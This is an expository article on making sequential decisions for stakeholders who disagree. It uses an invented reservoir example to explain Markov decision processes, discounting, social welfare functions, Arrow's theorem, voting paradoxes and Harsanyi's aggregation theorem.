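# Sequential decision-making under societal disagreement

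## The problem: one series of choices, many sets of values

Sequential decision-making under societal disagreement is the problem of choosing a series of actions on behalf of people who want different things. It draws on decision theory, which studies how to choose well when outcomes are uncertain, and on social choice theory, the study of collective decision procedures (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Social Choice Theory*). The standard methods for planning over many years start from one given objective. Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Remembering to Be Fair* that most research on fairness, by contrast, looks at single decisions.

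A stakeholder is any person or group whose preferences the decision should reflect. *Navigating the Social Welfare Frontier* (2025), a paper on planning with several objectives, mentions demographic groups in a democracy, parties with an interest in a company, and differences in values. The decision-maker acts on behalf of all the stakeholders and may be a council, a state, a planner or a machine.

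### A reservoir, two groups and one council

Take an invented council that runs a reservoir. Every spring it either releases the water to farmers downstream or stores it for fishers, whose boats work the reservoir itself. The state is the set of facts about the present situation that determine which actions are open and what they lead to. This reservoir has two states, full and low, and the council has two actions, release and store. A reward function gives a number for how good each action in each state is for a stakeholder that year. The figures below are invented too. (Farmers get something from a full reservoir even when the council stores, because their wells stay wet.)

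| Reservoir this spring | Action | Farmers' reward | Fishers' reward | Reservoir next spring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full | Release | 10 | 1 | Full or low, with equal chances |
| Full | Store | 3 | 6 | Full |
| Low | Release | 4 | 0 | Low |
| Low | Store | 0 | 1 | Full |

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, rewards and transition probabilities, which are the probabilities of moving from one state to the next. By definition, the next state depends only on the present state and action, so how the reservoir became full does not affect what happens to it next.

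Nashed, Svegliato and Blodgett (2023), in *Fairness and Sequential Decision Making*, discuss a similar case, in which a power plant sets prices and sometimes has to cut off whole neighbourhoods. The plant has a single reward function that combines the harm of outages with the cost of expensive or wasted power. Somebody had to choose how much weight to give each, and residents left without electricity might have chosen differently. The reservoir table has two reward columns because nobody has yet chosen the weights for that case.

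The horizon is the number of years over which the decision-maker counts rewards, and it may be infinite. The discount factor is the number between 0 and 1 by which a stakeholder multiplies a reward's value for each year of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 if it comes next year and 8.1 if it comes the year after. A discount factor below 1 keeps the total discounted reward finite when the horizon is infinite.

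A policy is a rule that says which action to take in every situation that may arise, for instance "release when full, store when low". (What governments adopt is public policy, a different thing.) Suppose for a moment that only the farmers counted, with a discount factor of 0.9 and no end date. Write F and L for the total discounted reward they can expect under that policy from a full and a low reservoir:

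F = 10 + 0.9 × (½F + ½L)
L = 0 + 0.9 × F

The solution is F ≈ 69 and L ≈ 62. Releasing every year from a low reservoir earns 4 a year forever, which comes to only 4 / (1 − 0.9) = 40. So the farmers themselves want the council to hold the water back in a low year.

### One choice, repeated choices, linked choices

That conclusion depends on the future. If the council had only one choice left before closing the reservoir, farmers facing a low reservoir would want release, since 4 is more than 0.

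Now suppose the council faces this choice every spring, but its decisions have no effect on later water levels, so the choices do not affect one another. Farmers would still want release in every low year, because giving up water would bring them nothing later. But repetition allows compromise, since the fishers can lose one year and win the next. If farmers are 60% of the stakeholders and the council follows the majority each spring, the farmers win ten years out of ten. Proportionality requires that a group's share of the outcomes it decides roughly match its share of the stakeholders, so the fishers would decide about four of those years.

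In a sequential choice like the one in the table, today's action changes what is possible tomorrow. Nashed and colleagues argue that "myopic" decision-making, which takes each case by itself, cannot adequately handle problems such as fighting wildfires, disaster relief or running a power grid. Compromise is also harder. Four years in ten are worth much less to the fishers if their turn comes when the reservoir is low, because storing then earns them 1 instead of 6. *Pluralistic Alignment Over Time* (2024), which deals with serving people whose preferences conflict, points out that later actions can make up for earlier losses, but only within what the possible changes of state allow. The decision-maker may therefore have to plan ahead to satisfy a group whose turn comes later.

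### Four kinds of disagreement

Farmers and fishers value different things, so their reward functions differ. Fishers want to store water every year, whatever their discount factor, because storing gives them more reward now and a full reservoir next spring. Patient farmers want to release water in full years and store it in low ones, so they disagree with the fishers only in full years.

People can also disagree about how much the future counts. Suppose a farmer with heavy debts has the same reward function as her neighbours but a discount factor of 0.3. Starting from a low reservoir, she values "release when full, store when low" at 3.7 and releasing every year at 5.7, so she prefers to release every year. With these figures, farmers' preferences switch at a discount factor of exactly 0.5. In *Social Welfare under Heterogeneous Time Preferences*, Bahmani, Paul and colleagues (2026) trace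 such differences to incentives, institutional roles and strategic priorities, and they consider it too restrictive in many settings to assume a common discount factor.

A disagreement about facts can lead to the same vote as a disagreement about values. Suppose another farmer has the usual rewards and a discount factor of 0.9, but believes that storing refills a low reservoir only one time in five. He estimates that storing in low years is worth about 25 and releasing every year 40, so he votes to release, as the indebted farmer does. Better measurements of the river could change his mind but not hers, and a ballot that lists "release" and "store" doesn't capture this difference.

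Finally, people now may be at odds with people later. Those who farm and fish here in forty years will depend on the water the council leaves, but they have no vote today. Their interests can conflict sharply with the council's decisions even if everyone alive agrees on how much to discount the future. With an annual discount factor of 0.9, everyone alive gives a reward forty years away about 1.5% of the weight of one today, while the people who receive it will count it in full.

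### From many preferences to one objective

*Policy Aggregation* (Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia, 2024) describes the resulting problem: individuals have different reward functions and different best policies in the same Markov decision process, but they need one collective policy. The decision-maker's options depend on what it knows about their preferences.

Ordinal preferences are rankings. From them, the council can learn that a fisher prefers storing to releasing, but not how strongly. Cardinal preferences are numbers, or utilities, in which the size of a difference has meaning, as in the table. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, rankings are a plausible limit for voting, where officials often cannot get more information from voters, but there is a case for using more when a planner is judging how well people fare.

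The Pareto principle, which needs only stakeholders' rankings of the options, holds that if every stakeholder prefers one option to another, the collective ranking must too. This rules out waste, such as opening the gates in midwinter when nobody can use the water. It does not help with the full reservoir, where farmers and fishers want opposite things, and Arrow's theorem sharply limits what any voting rule can add from rankings alone. Unanimous preferences can also rest on conflicting beliefs. In the encyclopedia's example, two men both prefer to fight a duel because each overestimates his chance of winning. No single estimate of the odds would justify both preferences, so their agreement is a poor reason to let them fight. The principle is more reliable when the outcomes are certain.

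With cardinal utilities the decision-maker can use a social welfare function, a formula that turns the stakeholders' utilities into one number to be maximised. (Arrow gave the same name to any rule that turns individual rankings into a collective one.) Alamdari and colleagues list three well-known ones in *Remembering to Be Fair*: the utilitarian sum, the Rawlsian minimum, which looks only at the worst-off stakeholder, and the Nash product, which multiplies the utilities together. Treat one full year as a single choice, with farmers and fishers as one stakeholder each:

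| Action in a full year | Farmers, fishers | Sum | Minimum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | 10, 1 | 11 | 1 | 10 |
| Store | 3, 6 | 9 | 3 | 18 |

Release is better under the sum, and storing is better under the other two formulas. So, at least in this case, choosing a formula already means choosing between the farmers and the fishers.

Each formula also relies on information that may not exist. If somebody objects that the fishers' scale is too small and doubles their numbers, the sums become 12 and 15, and storing wins. To add the utilities, the council needs an interpersonal comparison, a judgment that a gain to one stakeholder is larger or smaller than a loss to another. To use the minimum, it must judge who is worse off, and multiplying the fishers' numbers by ten reverses the result. Such rescaling doesn't change which option has the higher product, but moving the zero point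 can. If 5 is added to each of the fishers' numbers, the products are 60 for release and 33 for storing. Harsanyi's theorem is the best-known argument for using a sum.

### When the past matters

Under a history-dependent policy, the action may depend on what happened earlier as well as on the present state. The council would follow such a policy if it took turns. When the reservoir was full, it would release water if it had stored water the last time the reservoir was full, and otherwise store it. The council would therefore treat two identical full reservoirs differently. Whether a policy counts as history-dependent depends on how the modeller describes the state. If the state included whose turn it was, the council could take turns by looking only at the present state, because the memory would be stored there.

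A single stakeholder with a single discount factor does not need such a policy. *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process* (Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard result. If there are finitely many states and actions, and the aim is to maximize expected total discounted reward over an infinite horizon, then some policy that always takes the same action in the same state does as well as any other.

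This follows from the equations for F and L, in which the value of an action is this year's reward plus the discounted value of the state it leads to. Rewards already received are fixed, and every history that ends with a full reservoir leaves the same options open, so an action that is best after one such history is best after all of them. Tossing a coin to choose between two actions does not help either, because the average of their values is never higher than the larger one.

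*Robust Markov Decision Processes* (2026), an introduction to planning with uncertain models, notes that history-dependent policies can also be optimal, but they cannot do better than policies that ignore history. The same holds over a finite horizon, according to *First-order sensitivity of the optimal value in a Markov decision model* (2019), although the best action may then depend on the date. For example, patient farmers facing a low reservoir want to release water in the final year (4 against 0) but store it the year before (9 against 7.6).

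Such a stakeholder is also time-consistent, meaning that if she judges a plan best today, she will still judge it best when its later steps come due. With a discount factor of 0.9, she gives year six nine-tenths as much weight as year five, whether she compares them now or in year five.

All this still applies to several stakeholders if they share one discount factor and the council maximises the sum of their utilities. The council can add the two reward columns together and plan for one imaginary stakeholder who receives 11, 9, 4 and 1 in the four rows of the table. Releasing gives the higher summed reward in any single year when the reservoir is full. But with a discount factor of 0.9, the best policy from a full reservoir is to store every year, which is worth 90, while "release when full, store when low" is worth about 79.

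Other ways of balancing the stakeholders may require randomisation. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy gives one stakeholder more without giving another less. Feinstein and colleagues report that, under a shared discount factor, a policy that depends only on the state and the date can match any combination of totals that a Pareto-optimal policy achieves, provided it may randomise. In their example, one early choice imposes a lasting loss on one of two parties. At a discount factor of 0.9, that party's total loss is 9 and the other's is 0, and only a coin toss gives each an expected loss of 4.5.

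The merger requires a shared discount factor. Bahmani and colleagues prove that when discount factors differ, the policy with the highest sum may need memory, even if all stakeholders receive identical rewards. An expected total can also miss what people care about, because one party still bears the whole loss after the coin has landed. Alamdari and colleagues argue in *Remembering to Be Fair* that fairness often depends on who has already received what. For example, if the council has released the water in each of the last five full years, the fishers have a complaint that the water level does not reflect.

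## Why majority votes do not add up to one ranking

A majority vote between two policies has a clear winner if the number of voters is odd and nobody is indifferent. With three policies, the majority votes between pairs can contradict one another.

Suppose the reservoir is low and three stakeholders vote on how the council should run it from now on. The council can release every year, store every year, or switch, releasing when the reservoir is full and storing when it is low. The farmer with heavy debts wants release most and store least. A family that mostly farms but keeps one boat likes switching best, and would rather store than release. A hotel owner prefers storing because she wants a full lake. Her second choice is releasing, which keeps the lake low, because she can build her jetty for either level but not for a shoreline that keeps moving.

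| | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Release | Switch | Store |
| Family | Switch | Store | Release |
| Hotel owner | Store | Release | Switch |

The farmer and the hotel owner prefer release to switch. The farmer and the family prefer switch to store, and the family and the hotel owner prefer store to release. Each policy therefore beats one of the others and loses to the third, both by two votes to one, so whatever the council adopts, two of the three would rather have something else. This is the paradox of voting, which the Marquis de Condorcet discovered in 1785. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, the majority's preferences have no best option even though each person's ranking has one.

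The same problem can arise without the table's symmetry. D'Antoni (2024), in *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow*, gives an example where seven voters split three, two, one and one among four rankings, and every option still loses to another by four votes to three.

### Who sets the order

Councils often vote on two proposals at a time and put the winner up against the next one. If the chair opens with release against switch, release wins and then loses to store. If she opens with switch against store, switch wins and then loses to release. If she opens with store against release, store wins and then loses to switch. The policy that enters last always wins, so a chair who knows the three rankings can get whichever policy she likes, even when everyone votes honestly.

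The voting also has no natural end. Suppose that every change of policy costs each stakeholder 1 in new equipment, and that each of them gains more than 1 by moving to a policy they rank higher. One majority votes to move from release to store, another from store to switch, and a third from switch back to release. Each stakeholder has voted for two of the three changes and paid 3 to end up with the original policy. All three would rather have skipped the votes, so the series as a whole violates the Pareto principle, although no single vote does.

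Decision theorists call such a loop a money pump. This one works only if voters look no further than the next vote. The council could also limit the number of votes, but then the order of the votes would again decide the result.

### Arrow's theorem

Kenneth Arrow asked in 1951 whether any other rule could do better. He considered rules that take everybody's ranking of the options and return one collective ranking, and he wanted them to meet certain conditions. The modern version has five:

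- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of rankings. With three people, three options and ties allowed, there are 2,197 combinations.
- **Social ordering.** The result is always a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- **Weak Pareto.** The rule obeys the Pareto principle whenever everyone's preference is strict.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is nobody whose strict preferences always prevail, whatever the others want.
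- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The collective ranking of two options depends only on how each person ranks those two.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are more than two options. Majority voting meets three of them, but for some combinations of preferences it produces no ranking.

To see why the conditions clash, suppose a rule sides with the farmer when he prefers release to switch and the other two prefer the opposite. Suppose also that all three prefer switch to store. The collective ranking then puts release above switch and, by weak Pareto, switch above store, so release must be above store. But the family and the hotel owner may both prefer store to release, since nothing so far settles how they rank those two. By independence, how anyone ranks switch cannot affect the collective ranking of release and store. The rule therefore sides with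 the farmer on this pair too, even when both of the others disagree with him. The same argument with the options in different roles extends his power to every pair.

D’Antoni completes the proof for three people with strict rankings. Whether a person wins when alone against the other two is a single yes or no, the same for every pair of options. Weak Pareto already settles the unanimous votes, so three such answers describe the whole rule, and only eight rules remain:

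- If nobody wins alone, the rule is majority voting, and the table above produces a cycle.
- If everybody wins alone, the minority always prevails, and the same table produces the cycle in reverse.
- If exactly one person wins alone, that person is a dictator. There are three such rules.
- If two people win alone, the third loses every vote that isn't unanimous. There are three of these rules too, and each produces a cycle for some set of rankings. For example, let the farmer and the family be the two who win alone. Everyone prefers store to release, only the family prefers release to switch, and only the farmer prefers switch to store. All three preferences prevail, which makes a cycle.

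There are 128 rules to check with four people and 32,768 with five, but D'Antoni also gives a general procedure for finding rankings that make any given non-dictatorial rule produce a cycle. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (Livson and Prokopenko, 2025) extends his result to rankings with ties. So a decision-maker who keeps the other conditions cannot eliminate cycles by finding a better way to count votes.

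### What each escape gives up

Unrestricted domain is the natural condition to drop if the decision-maker already knows something about people's preferences. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each person likes options less the further they lie from their favourite on either side. With three options, nobody ranks the middle one last. No line fits the reservoir table, because each policy is somebody's last choice. If the hotel owner instead ranked store first, switch second and release last, switch would lie in the middle and beat each of the others by two votes to one.

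Duncan Black showed in 1948 that when preferences are single-peaked and the number of voters is odd, majority voting always gives a ranking, with the median voter's favourite at the top. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry cites evidence that deliberation sometimes moves people's preferences towards this kind of structure, but a council can't count on it. Votes over streams of benefits can also cycle when stakeholders differ in patience.

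Relaxing social ordering looks less promising. One could require consistency only of strict collective preferences, not of ties. Allan Gibbard showed that the only rules this allows are ones where some group decides whenever it is unanimous and each of its members has a veto.

The council could hold a lottery, drawing one of the three ballots at random and adopting its first choice. Everyone would have the same influence, and a policy that everyone ranks below another could never win. But the lottery would give each policy a one-in-three chance rather than rank them, and one person's ballot would decide the outcome. The council would also have to draw once and keep to the result. If it drew a new ballot every spring, it would follow none of the three policies, and farmers might give up water one year for a release that never came.

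The Borda count violates independence. With four options, each voter gives four points to their first choice, three to the second, two to the third and one to the last. If three voters rank the options ABCD, BACD and BACD, B gets 11 points and A gets 10. If the first voter then moves B from second place to last, B falls to 9 points and A wins, although no voter has changed their mind about A against B. I think losing independence matters less than it sounds, because independence is hard to defend.

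The encyclopedia entry notes that people have written little to justify independence. Its example is the 2000 American presidential election, where independence requires that the collective ranking of Gore and Bush not depend on what voters thought of Nader, who was on the same ballot. The practical drawback of the Borda count is that adding a hopeless policy to the list can change which of the serious ones wins. The first voter can also gain by lying about B, and the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem shows that almost every voting rule is open to this kind of lying.

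Ratings in place of rankings give up Arrow's restriction on what people may put on the ballot. Suppose the three stakeholders grade the policies on a shared scale:

| | Release | Switch | Store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Farmer | Excellent | Good | Poor |
| Family | Poor | Excellent | Acceptable |
| Hotel owner | Acceptable | Poor | Good |
| Median grade | Acceptable | Good | Acceptable |

The grades are consistent with the rankings that produced the cycle, but "switch" now wins. With an odd number of people, ranking options by their median grade meets all five conditions when those conditions are restated for grades. Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem did not cover this kind of voting.

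Grading works only if the words mean the same to everyone. If the farmer grades more harshly and calls switch "acceptable", all three policies tie, even though his ranking is unchanged. When people's thresholds for each grade can differ widely, the grades carry no more information than rankings do, and a result similar to Arrow's applies again.

### Many issues, one vote each

A council might hope to avoid all this by asking only yes-or-no questions, since two options cannot form a cycle. Suppose five voters decide three separate issues:

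| Voter | Issue 1 | Issue 2 | Issue 3 | Issues won |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | No | 1 |
| B | No | Yes | No | 1 |
| C | No | No | Yes | 1 |
| D | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| E | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Result | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | Yes, 3–2 | |

D and E support all three issues, and A, B and C each support a different one. Every issue therefore passes by three votes to two, but A, B and C each lose on two of the three. *The Price of Majority Support* (2022) credits this paradox to the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer (2025) use the same five voters in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe's Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*. They assume that each voter prefers the package that matches their views on more issues, and point out that the exact opposite of the whole result would then beat it by three to two.

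Majority votes between whole packages also produce a cycle again. If the group starts with "no" on all three issues, A, D and E would vote to change the first to "yes", then B, D and E would change the second, and C, D and E the third. The package is then "yes" on all three issues, which A, B and C would vote to replace with "no" on all three.

Anscombe's paradox cannot occur if the majorities average at least 75% of voters across the issues, but here they average 60%. According to *Computing the Best Policy That Survives a Vote* (2023), it also cannot occur if every pair of voters disagrees on fewer than about 41% of the issues, but A and B disagree on two out of three. The paradox is therefore a problem for societies where majorities are narrow and people divide differently from one issue to the next.

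When all issues count equally, a partial remedy exists because some package always agrees with the majority on more than half of the issues and does not lose to its opposite. In the example, the council could change the third issue to "no". Four of the five voters would then get their way on two issues, but C would not get their way on any, a result that proportional rules are designed to prevent. The guarantee fails when voters disagree about which issues matter most. Baharav and colleagues construct cases with only two sets of weights in which every package that does not lose to its opposite is very far from the issue-by-issue result.

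### Several dimensions and control of the agenda

Many public decisions concern amounts, and often several amounts at once. Suppose the council must set the yearly release of water and the water charge, both as percentage changes from today. Voter 1 wants no change, voter 2 wants 10% more water at today's charge, and voter 3 wants today's release with a charge 10% higher. Each prefers whichever proposal lies closer to their ideal on a graph with the two amounts as its axes. In this invented case, the council starts from an increase of 3% in both and holds five votes:

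| Proposal (release, charge) | Distance from voter 1's ideal | Voter 2's | Voter 3's | In favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3, +3 (start) | 4.2 | 7.6 | 7.6 | |
| +6, +6 | 8.5 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 2 and 3 |
| +6, −5 | 7.8 | 6.4 | 16.2 | 1 and 2 |
| +14, +3 | 14.3 | 5.0 | 15.7 | 2 and 3 |
| −13, +3 | 13.3 | 23.2 | 14.8 | 1 and 3 |
| +6, +22 | 22.8 | 22.4 | 13.4 | 2 and 3 |

Each proposal beats the previous one by two votes to one, yet all three voters like the last proposal much less than the first.

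McKelvey's *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models* (1979) proves that this is the normal case when options vary in several dimensions, because a chain of majority votes generally leads from almost any point to almost any other. McKelvey notes that the chain can even end at a point that everybody likes less than some alternative. Palfrey adds in his memoir, *Richard Drummond McKelvey*, that the proof contains a procedure that a clever agenda setter could follow.

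An unbeatable proposal exists only when the voters' ideal points have a rare kind of symmetry. Feld, Grofman and Miller (1989), in *Limits on Agenda Control in Spatial Voting Games*, explain this symmetry with median lines, which have no more than half of the ideal points on either side. A proposal is unbeatable only if every median line passes through it.

Still, Feld and colleagues doubt that agenda setters have nearly unlimited power. The setter must know everyone's preferences, and voters must be willing to vote for proposals they only barely prefer. If the median lines all pass close to one central point, moving policy far from that point requires an impractically long agenda or large swings back and forth. Voters who know the whole agenda in advance can look ahead and vote accordingly, which narrows the possible outcomes.

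The outcome also depends on procedure. Parliaments in the Anglo-American tradition normally put the status quo into the final vote, so a proposal has to beat it directly. Under that rule, the council in the example could never reach the last row, because all three voters prefer the starting point. *Bonding, Structure and the Stability of Political Parties* similarly argues that decisions in the US House of Representatives rarely look like pure majority rule because of the House's structures and procedures.

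*Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models* (Shepsle, 1979) considers another institutional answer, voting on one dimension at a time. In the example, the median voter on each dimension wants no change, so the council would settle on voter 1's ideal. But voters 2 and 3 would both prefer a 4% increase on each dimension. The outcome is stable only because the rules keep that package off the agenda. Institutions limit the chaos, but part of the result comes from the procedure, and stakeholders who can foresee its effects will disagree about the procedure too.

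### What a planner can get from rankings

The planning equations for the reservoir required a number for every outcome. No set of numbers can reproduce the majority's preferences in the first table, because release would have to score higher than switch, switch higher than store, and store higher than release. A council that wants one objective to follow for many years therefore cannot take it directly from majority votes.

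A decision-maker can get a consistent ranking in special cases, for instance when preferences are single-peaked, or it can use a rule such as the Borda count and accept that adding or removing an option may change how the others rank. Otherwise it needs to know more than the order in which people rank the options. Amartya Sen showed that Arrow's impossibility persists with cardinal utilities, which measure how strongly each person prefers one option to another, unless the decision-maker can also compare one person's utilities with another's.

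## Adding up utilities: what Harsanyi's theorem assumes

The council can learn how strongly people prefer one policy to another by asking them about gambles. When the reservoir starts full, the patient farmers like switching best, then releasing every year, then storing every year. The council can ask them to choose between releasing for certain and a lottery that gives switching with probability p and storing otherwise. If they are indifferent when p is 0.54, the council can score storing as 0, releasing as 0.54 and switching as 1.

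In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern identified the conditions under which such scores account for all of a person's choices between lotteries. The person must be able to compare any two lotteries, their preferences must not form cycles, and very small changes in the odds must not reverse a strict preference. The person must also obey the independence axiom, which is unrelated to Arrow's condition of the same name. For example, a farmer who prefers switching to releasing must also prefer a coin toss between switching and storing to a coin toss between releasing and storing.

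Anyone who meets these conditions ranks lotteries by expected utility, the average of the outcomes' scores weighted by the outcomes' probabilities. The zero point and unit of the scores are arbitrary, so the farmers' discounted totals of 30, 51 and 69 carry the same information as 0, 0.54 and 1.

### The theorem and its proof

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, applied this theory to the group as well as to its members. His aggregation theorem has four premises:

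1. Each stakeholder's preferences between lotteries obey expected utility theory.
2. So do the decision-maker's preferences.
3. Everybody uses the same probabilities.
4. The Pareto principle holds in a strong form. If all stakeholders are indifferent between two lotteries, so is the decision-maker. If at least one of them prefers the first lottery and nobody prefers the second, the decision-maker prefers the first.

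Let U₁ to Uₙ be the stakeholders' utilities and W the decision-maker's. The theorem, as Mongin and Pivato (2018) state it in *Social Evaluation Under Risk and Uncertainty*, is that there are positive weights a₁ to aₙ and a constant b such that, for every lottery p,

W(p) = a₁U₁(p) + … + aₙUₙ(p) + b

The constant has no effect on the ranking. If we assume only the indifference half of the Pareto principle, the formula still holds, but some weights may be zero or negative. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, prefers this weaker version because it lets a group count a sociopath's wishes against an option. He applies the theorem to policies in a Markov decision process and notes that the same weights hold in every state and for every policy. So the council cannot give the fishers extra weight when the reservoir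 is low.

The proof takes three steps. First, if two lotteries give every stakeholder the same expected utility, everybody is indifferent between them, and so is the decision-maker. W can therefore depend only on the list of expected utilities. Second, if a coin toss decides between two lotteries, each stakeholder's expected utility is halfway between the utilities of the two lotteries. So is W, because the decision-maker also obeys expected utility theory. The same holds for any other odds. A function that preserves averages in this way cannot curve, so it must be a weighted sum plus a constant. Third, W must rise when one stakeholder's utility rises and the others' stay the same, so each stakeholder's weight is positive.

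Harsanyi's proof was incomplete, but later authors repaired it. *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025) shows that if the decision-maker violates the Pareto principle only slightly, the objective is still close to a weighted sum.

### Tossing a coin for one good

In a 1967 comment on Harsanyi's paper *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Peter Diamond argued that a group should not obey expected utility theory. Epstein and Segal (1992) retell his example in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*. A government has one indivisible good and two identical citizens, A and B. It can give the good to A outright or toss a coin to decide who gets it. If it cares equally about both citizens, it is indifferent between A having the good and B having it. The independence axiom of expected utility theory then requires it to be indifferent between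 giving the good to A and tossing the coin. Many people think the toss is better because it gives B a fair chance.

Epstein and Segal also cite the trial of a seaman named Holmes, who helped force passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a shipwreck in 1841. The judge said the crew should have drawn lots, which would have put people with equal rights on an equal footing and guarded against partiality. The point about equal footing conflicts with Harsanyi's theorem, but he could accept the point about partiality, since a biased crew may choose badly.

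Harsanyi replied in 1975 that lotteries don't make an allocation fairer. Even if they did, he argued, an official lottery would be unnecessary because everyone has already had a draw in the "great biological lottery" of birth. He added that a government that valued randomness for its own sake ought to reshuffle people's genes, which hardly anyone wants. Epstein and Segal don't want that either, but their theory doesn't necessarily call for it. In their theory, a lottery improves matters only when society ranks the options equally, and it may no longer do so after nature's draw.

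A related objection is that the government could never stop tossing. If a toss is better than giving the good to A, it should still be better after A has won the first toss. Epstein and Segal answer that A and B are then no longer in the same position, because B has had a chance and lost. A decision-maker who respects the procedure will therefore accept the result.

This needs a formula that accounts for the lost chance. In their example, a society has one indivisible unit of health, worth 10 to whoever gets it, and two units of money. The first unit of money is worth 2 to either person and the second is worth 1 more. The society maximises the product of the two people's expected utilities. Its best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, which gives each an expected utility of 7.

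Suppose person 1 wins the health. If the society divides the money as planned, the utilities are 12 and 2, with a product of 24. If it gives all the money to the loser, the utilities are 10 and 3, with a product of 30. A society that applied its formula again at this point would therefore break its plan. If both people foresaw this, each person's expected utility would be only 6.5.

Epstein and Segal solve this by replacing u₁u₂ with u₁u₂ + 12u₁ + 2u₂ after person 1 has won. The 12 and the 2 are the utilities that person 2 and person 1, respectively, would have received if the coin had landed the other way. The original plan now scores 172 and the alternative 156, so the society keeps to the original plan. Diamond's view is therefore consistent, but it requires a history-dependent policy, whereas a decision-maker who maximises Harsanyi's sum can ignore the past toss.

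*Social welfare functions and fairness* replies instead that tossing a coin is a procedure for choosing between prospects, so it doesn't belong among the prospects that society ranks. The council could then maximise the sum and use a coin to break ties. But this protects B only in an exact tie. If A would gain 1% more from the good than B, maximising the sum gives it to A outright, and if the same choice comes up every year, A gets it every year.

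### Utility and welfare

Harsanyi believed that his theorem supported utilitarianism, the doctrine that the best outcome is the one with the greatest total welfare. Amartya Sen and John Weymark objected that von Neumann-Morgenstern utility need not measure welfare.

Suppose the council could measure welfare directly, and found that everyone's utility was the square root of their welfare because people are cautious about gambles. One policy gives two stakeholders welfare levels of 100 and 0, and another gives them 36 each. The first has the higher total welfare, 100 compared with 72. But the utilities are 10 and 0 under the first policy and 6 each under the second, so the second has the higher total utility, 12 compared with 10. With equal weights, Harsanyi's sum therefore ranks the second policy higher, while utilitarianism ranks the first higher because it adds up welfare.

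The axioms allow such a case. If a person's utilities are all positive, cubing the utility of each lottery leaves the ranking of lotteries unchanged. But the person chooses between lotteries by the average of the original utilities, not the average of their cubes. The council can learn about the person's attitude to risk from the original utilities, but Sen saw no obligation to treat them as a measure of welfare. Harsanyi answered that anyone who maximises the sum of utilities while refusing to call it welfare is only disguising utilitarianism.

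Greaves defends Harsanyi in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, arguing that before decision theory, words like "well-being" did not refer to any one precise scale. People could say that one life was going better than another, but not what would make one improvement exactly twice as large as another. If she is right, Harsanyi was proposing a way to make a vague word exact, not confusing utility with some other well-defined quantity, and the dispute is about what the word means. Mongin and Pivato take a middle position. They agree that the axioms don't show that utility measures welfare, but object that the fiercest critics go from saying it might not to saying it does not. Further axioms could show that it does.

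The dispute matters more to a utilitarian than to the council. If the council accepts the four premises, it has to maximise a weighted sum of the utilities, whatever they measure. But Sen's objection affects which weights are reasonable, because a farmer who refuses a gamble may be timid rather than indifferent to what he could win.

### Shared probabilities and complete rankings

The theorem assumes that everyone uses the same probabilities, which is easy to miss because a lottery's odds are stated, unlike those of a real policy. If stakeholders disagree about the odds as well as about values, the theorem's other premises generally contradict one another. Pitis suggests that the decision-maker could use its own probabilities to work out what each stakeholder should prefer, though this may differ from what they do prefer. Differences in patience cause a separate problem, because the plan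 with the highest weighted sum of utilities today may not have the highest sum later.

Expected utility theory also assumes that people can rank any two lotteries. The family with one boat may not know whether a season's fishing is worth one good harvest or three. We can represent its preferences with a set of utility functions, one for each view it finds reasonable. The family then prefers one option to another only if the first has at least as high an expected utility under every function and a higher one under at least one.

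Harsanyi's result carries over to such people. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) derives a sum of expected utilities without assuming that everyone can rank everything or that the decision-maker can compare people's utilities. (With a finite population it is an ordinary sum, but its terms may be more complicated than single numbers.)

In an earlier result by Danan, Gajdos and Tallon, the decision-maker also has a set of utility functions. The Pareto principle implies that each of these functions is a weighted sum of one function from each stakeholder. This leaves the council free to ignore some of the stakeholders' functions. For example, it could use only the family's function that values fishing at a single harvest, which would settle the family's doubts without consulting them.

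*Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk* (2026) adds a principle that prevents this. If no stakeholder judges one lottery to be at least as good as another, the decision-maker must not either. Under a technical condition, the decision-maker's set must then include every combination of the stakeholders' functions, suitably weighted. As a result, a council with many objectives will often be unable to say which policy is best.

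### Where the weights come from

The premises guarantee that weights exist, but they don't say what the weights are. As in the single full year, the choice of scale can decide the result. These are the totals for a discount factor of 0.9 and a full start:

| Policy | Farmers | Fishers | Sum | Sum with farmers' rewards doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Store every year | 30 | 60 | 90 | 120 |
| Release when full, store when low | 69 | 10 | 79 | 148 |
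| Release every year | 51 | 2 | 53 | 104 |

Doubling the farmers' rewards leaves their preferences unchanged, including those between lotteries, but it changes the best policy from storing every year to releasing in full years. Multiplying their rewards by any number above about 1.28 has the same effect.

Watching what people do doesn't reveal the scale of their utilities. As Alamdari and colleagues point out in *Policy Aggregation*, if a reward function explains someone's behaviour, twice that function explains it equally well. A farmer who reports his own utilities also has a reason to exaggerate them.

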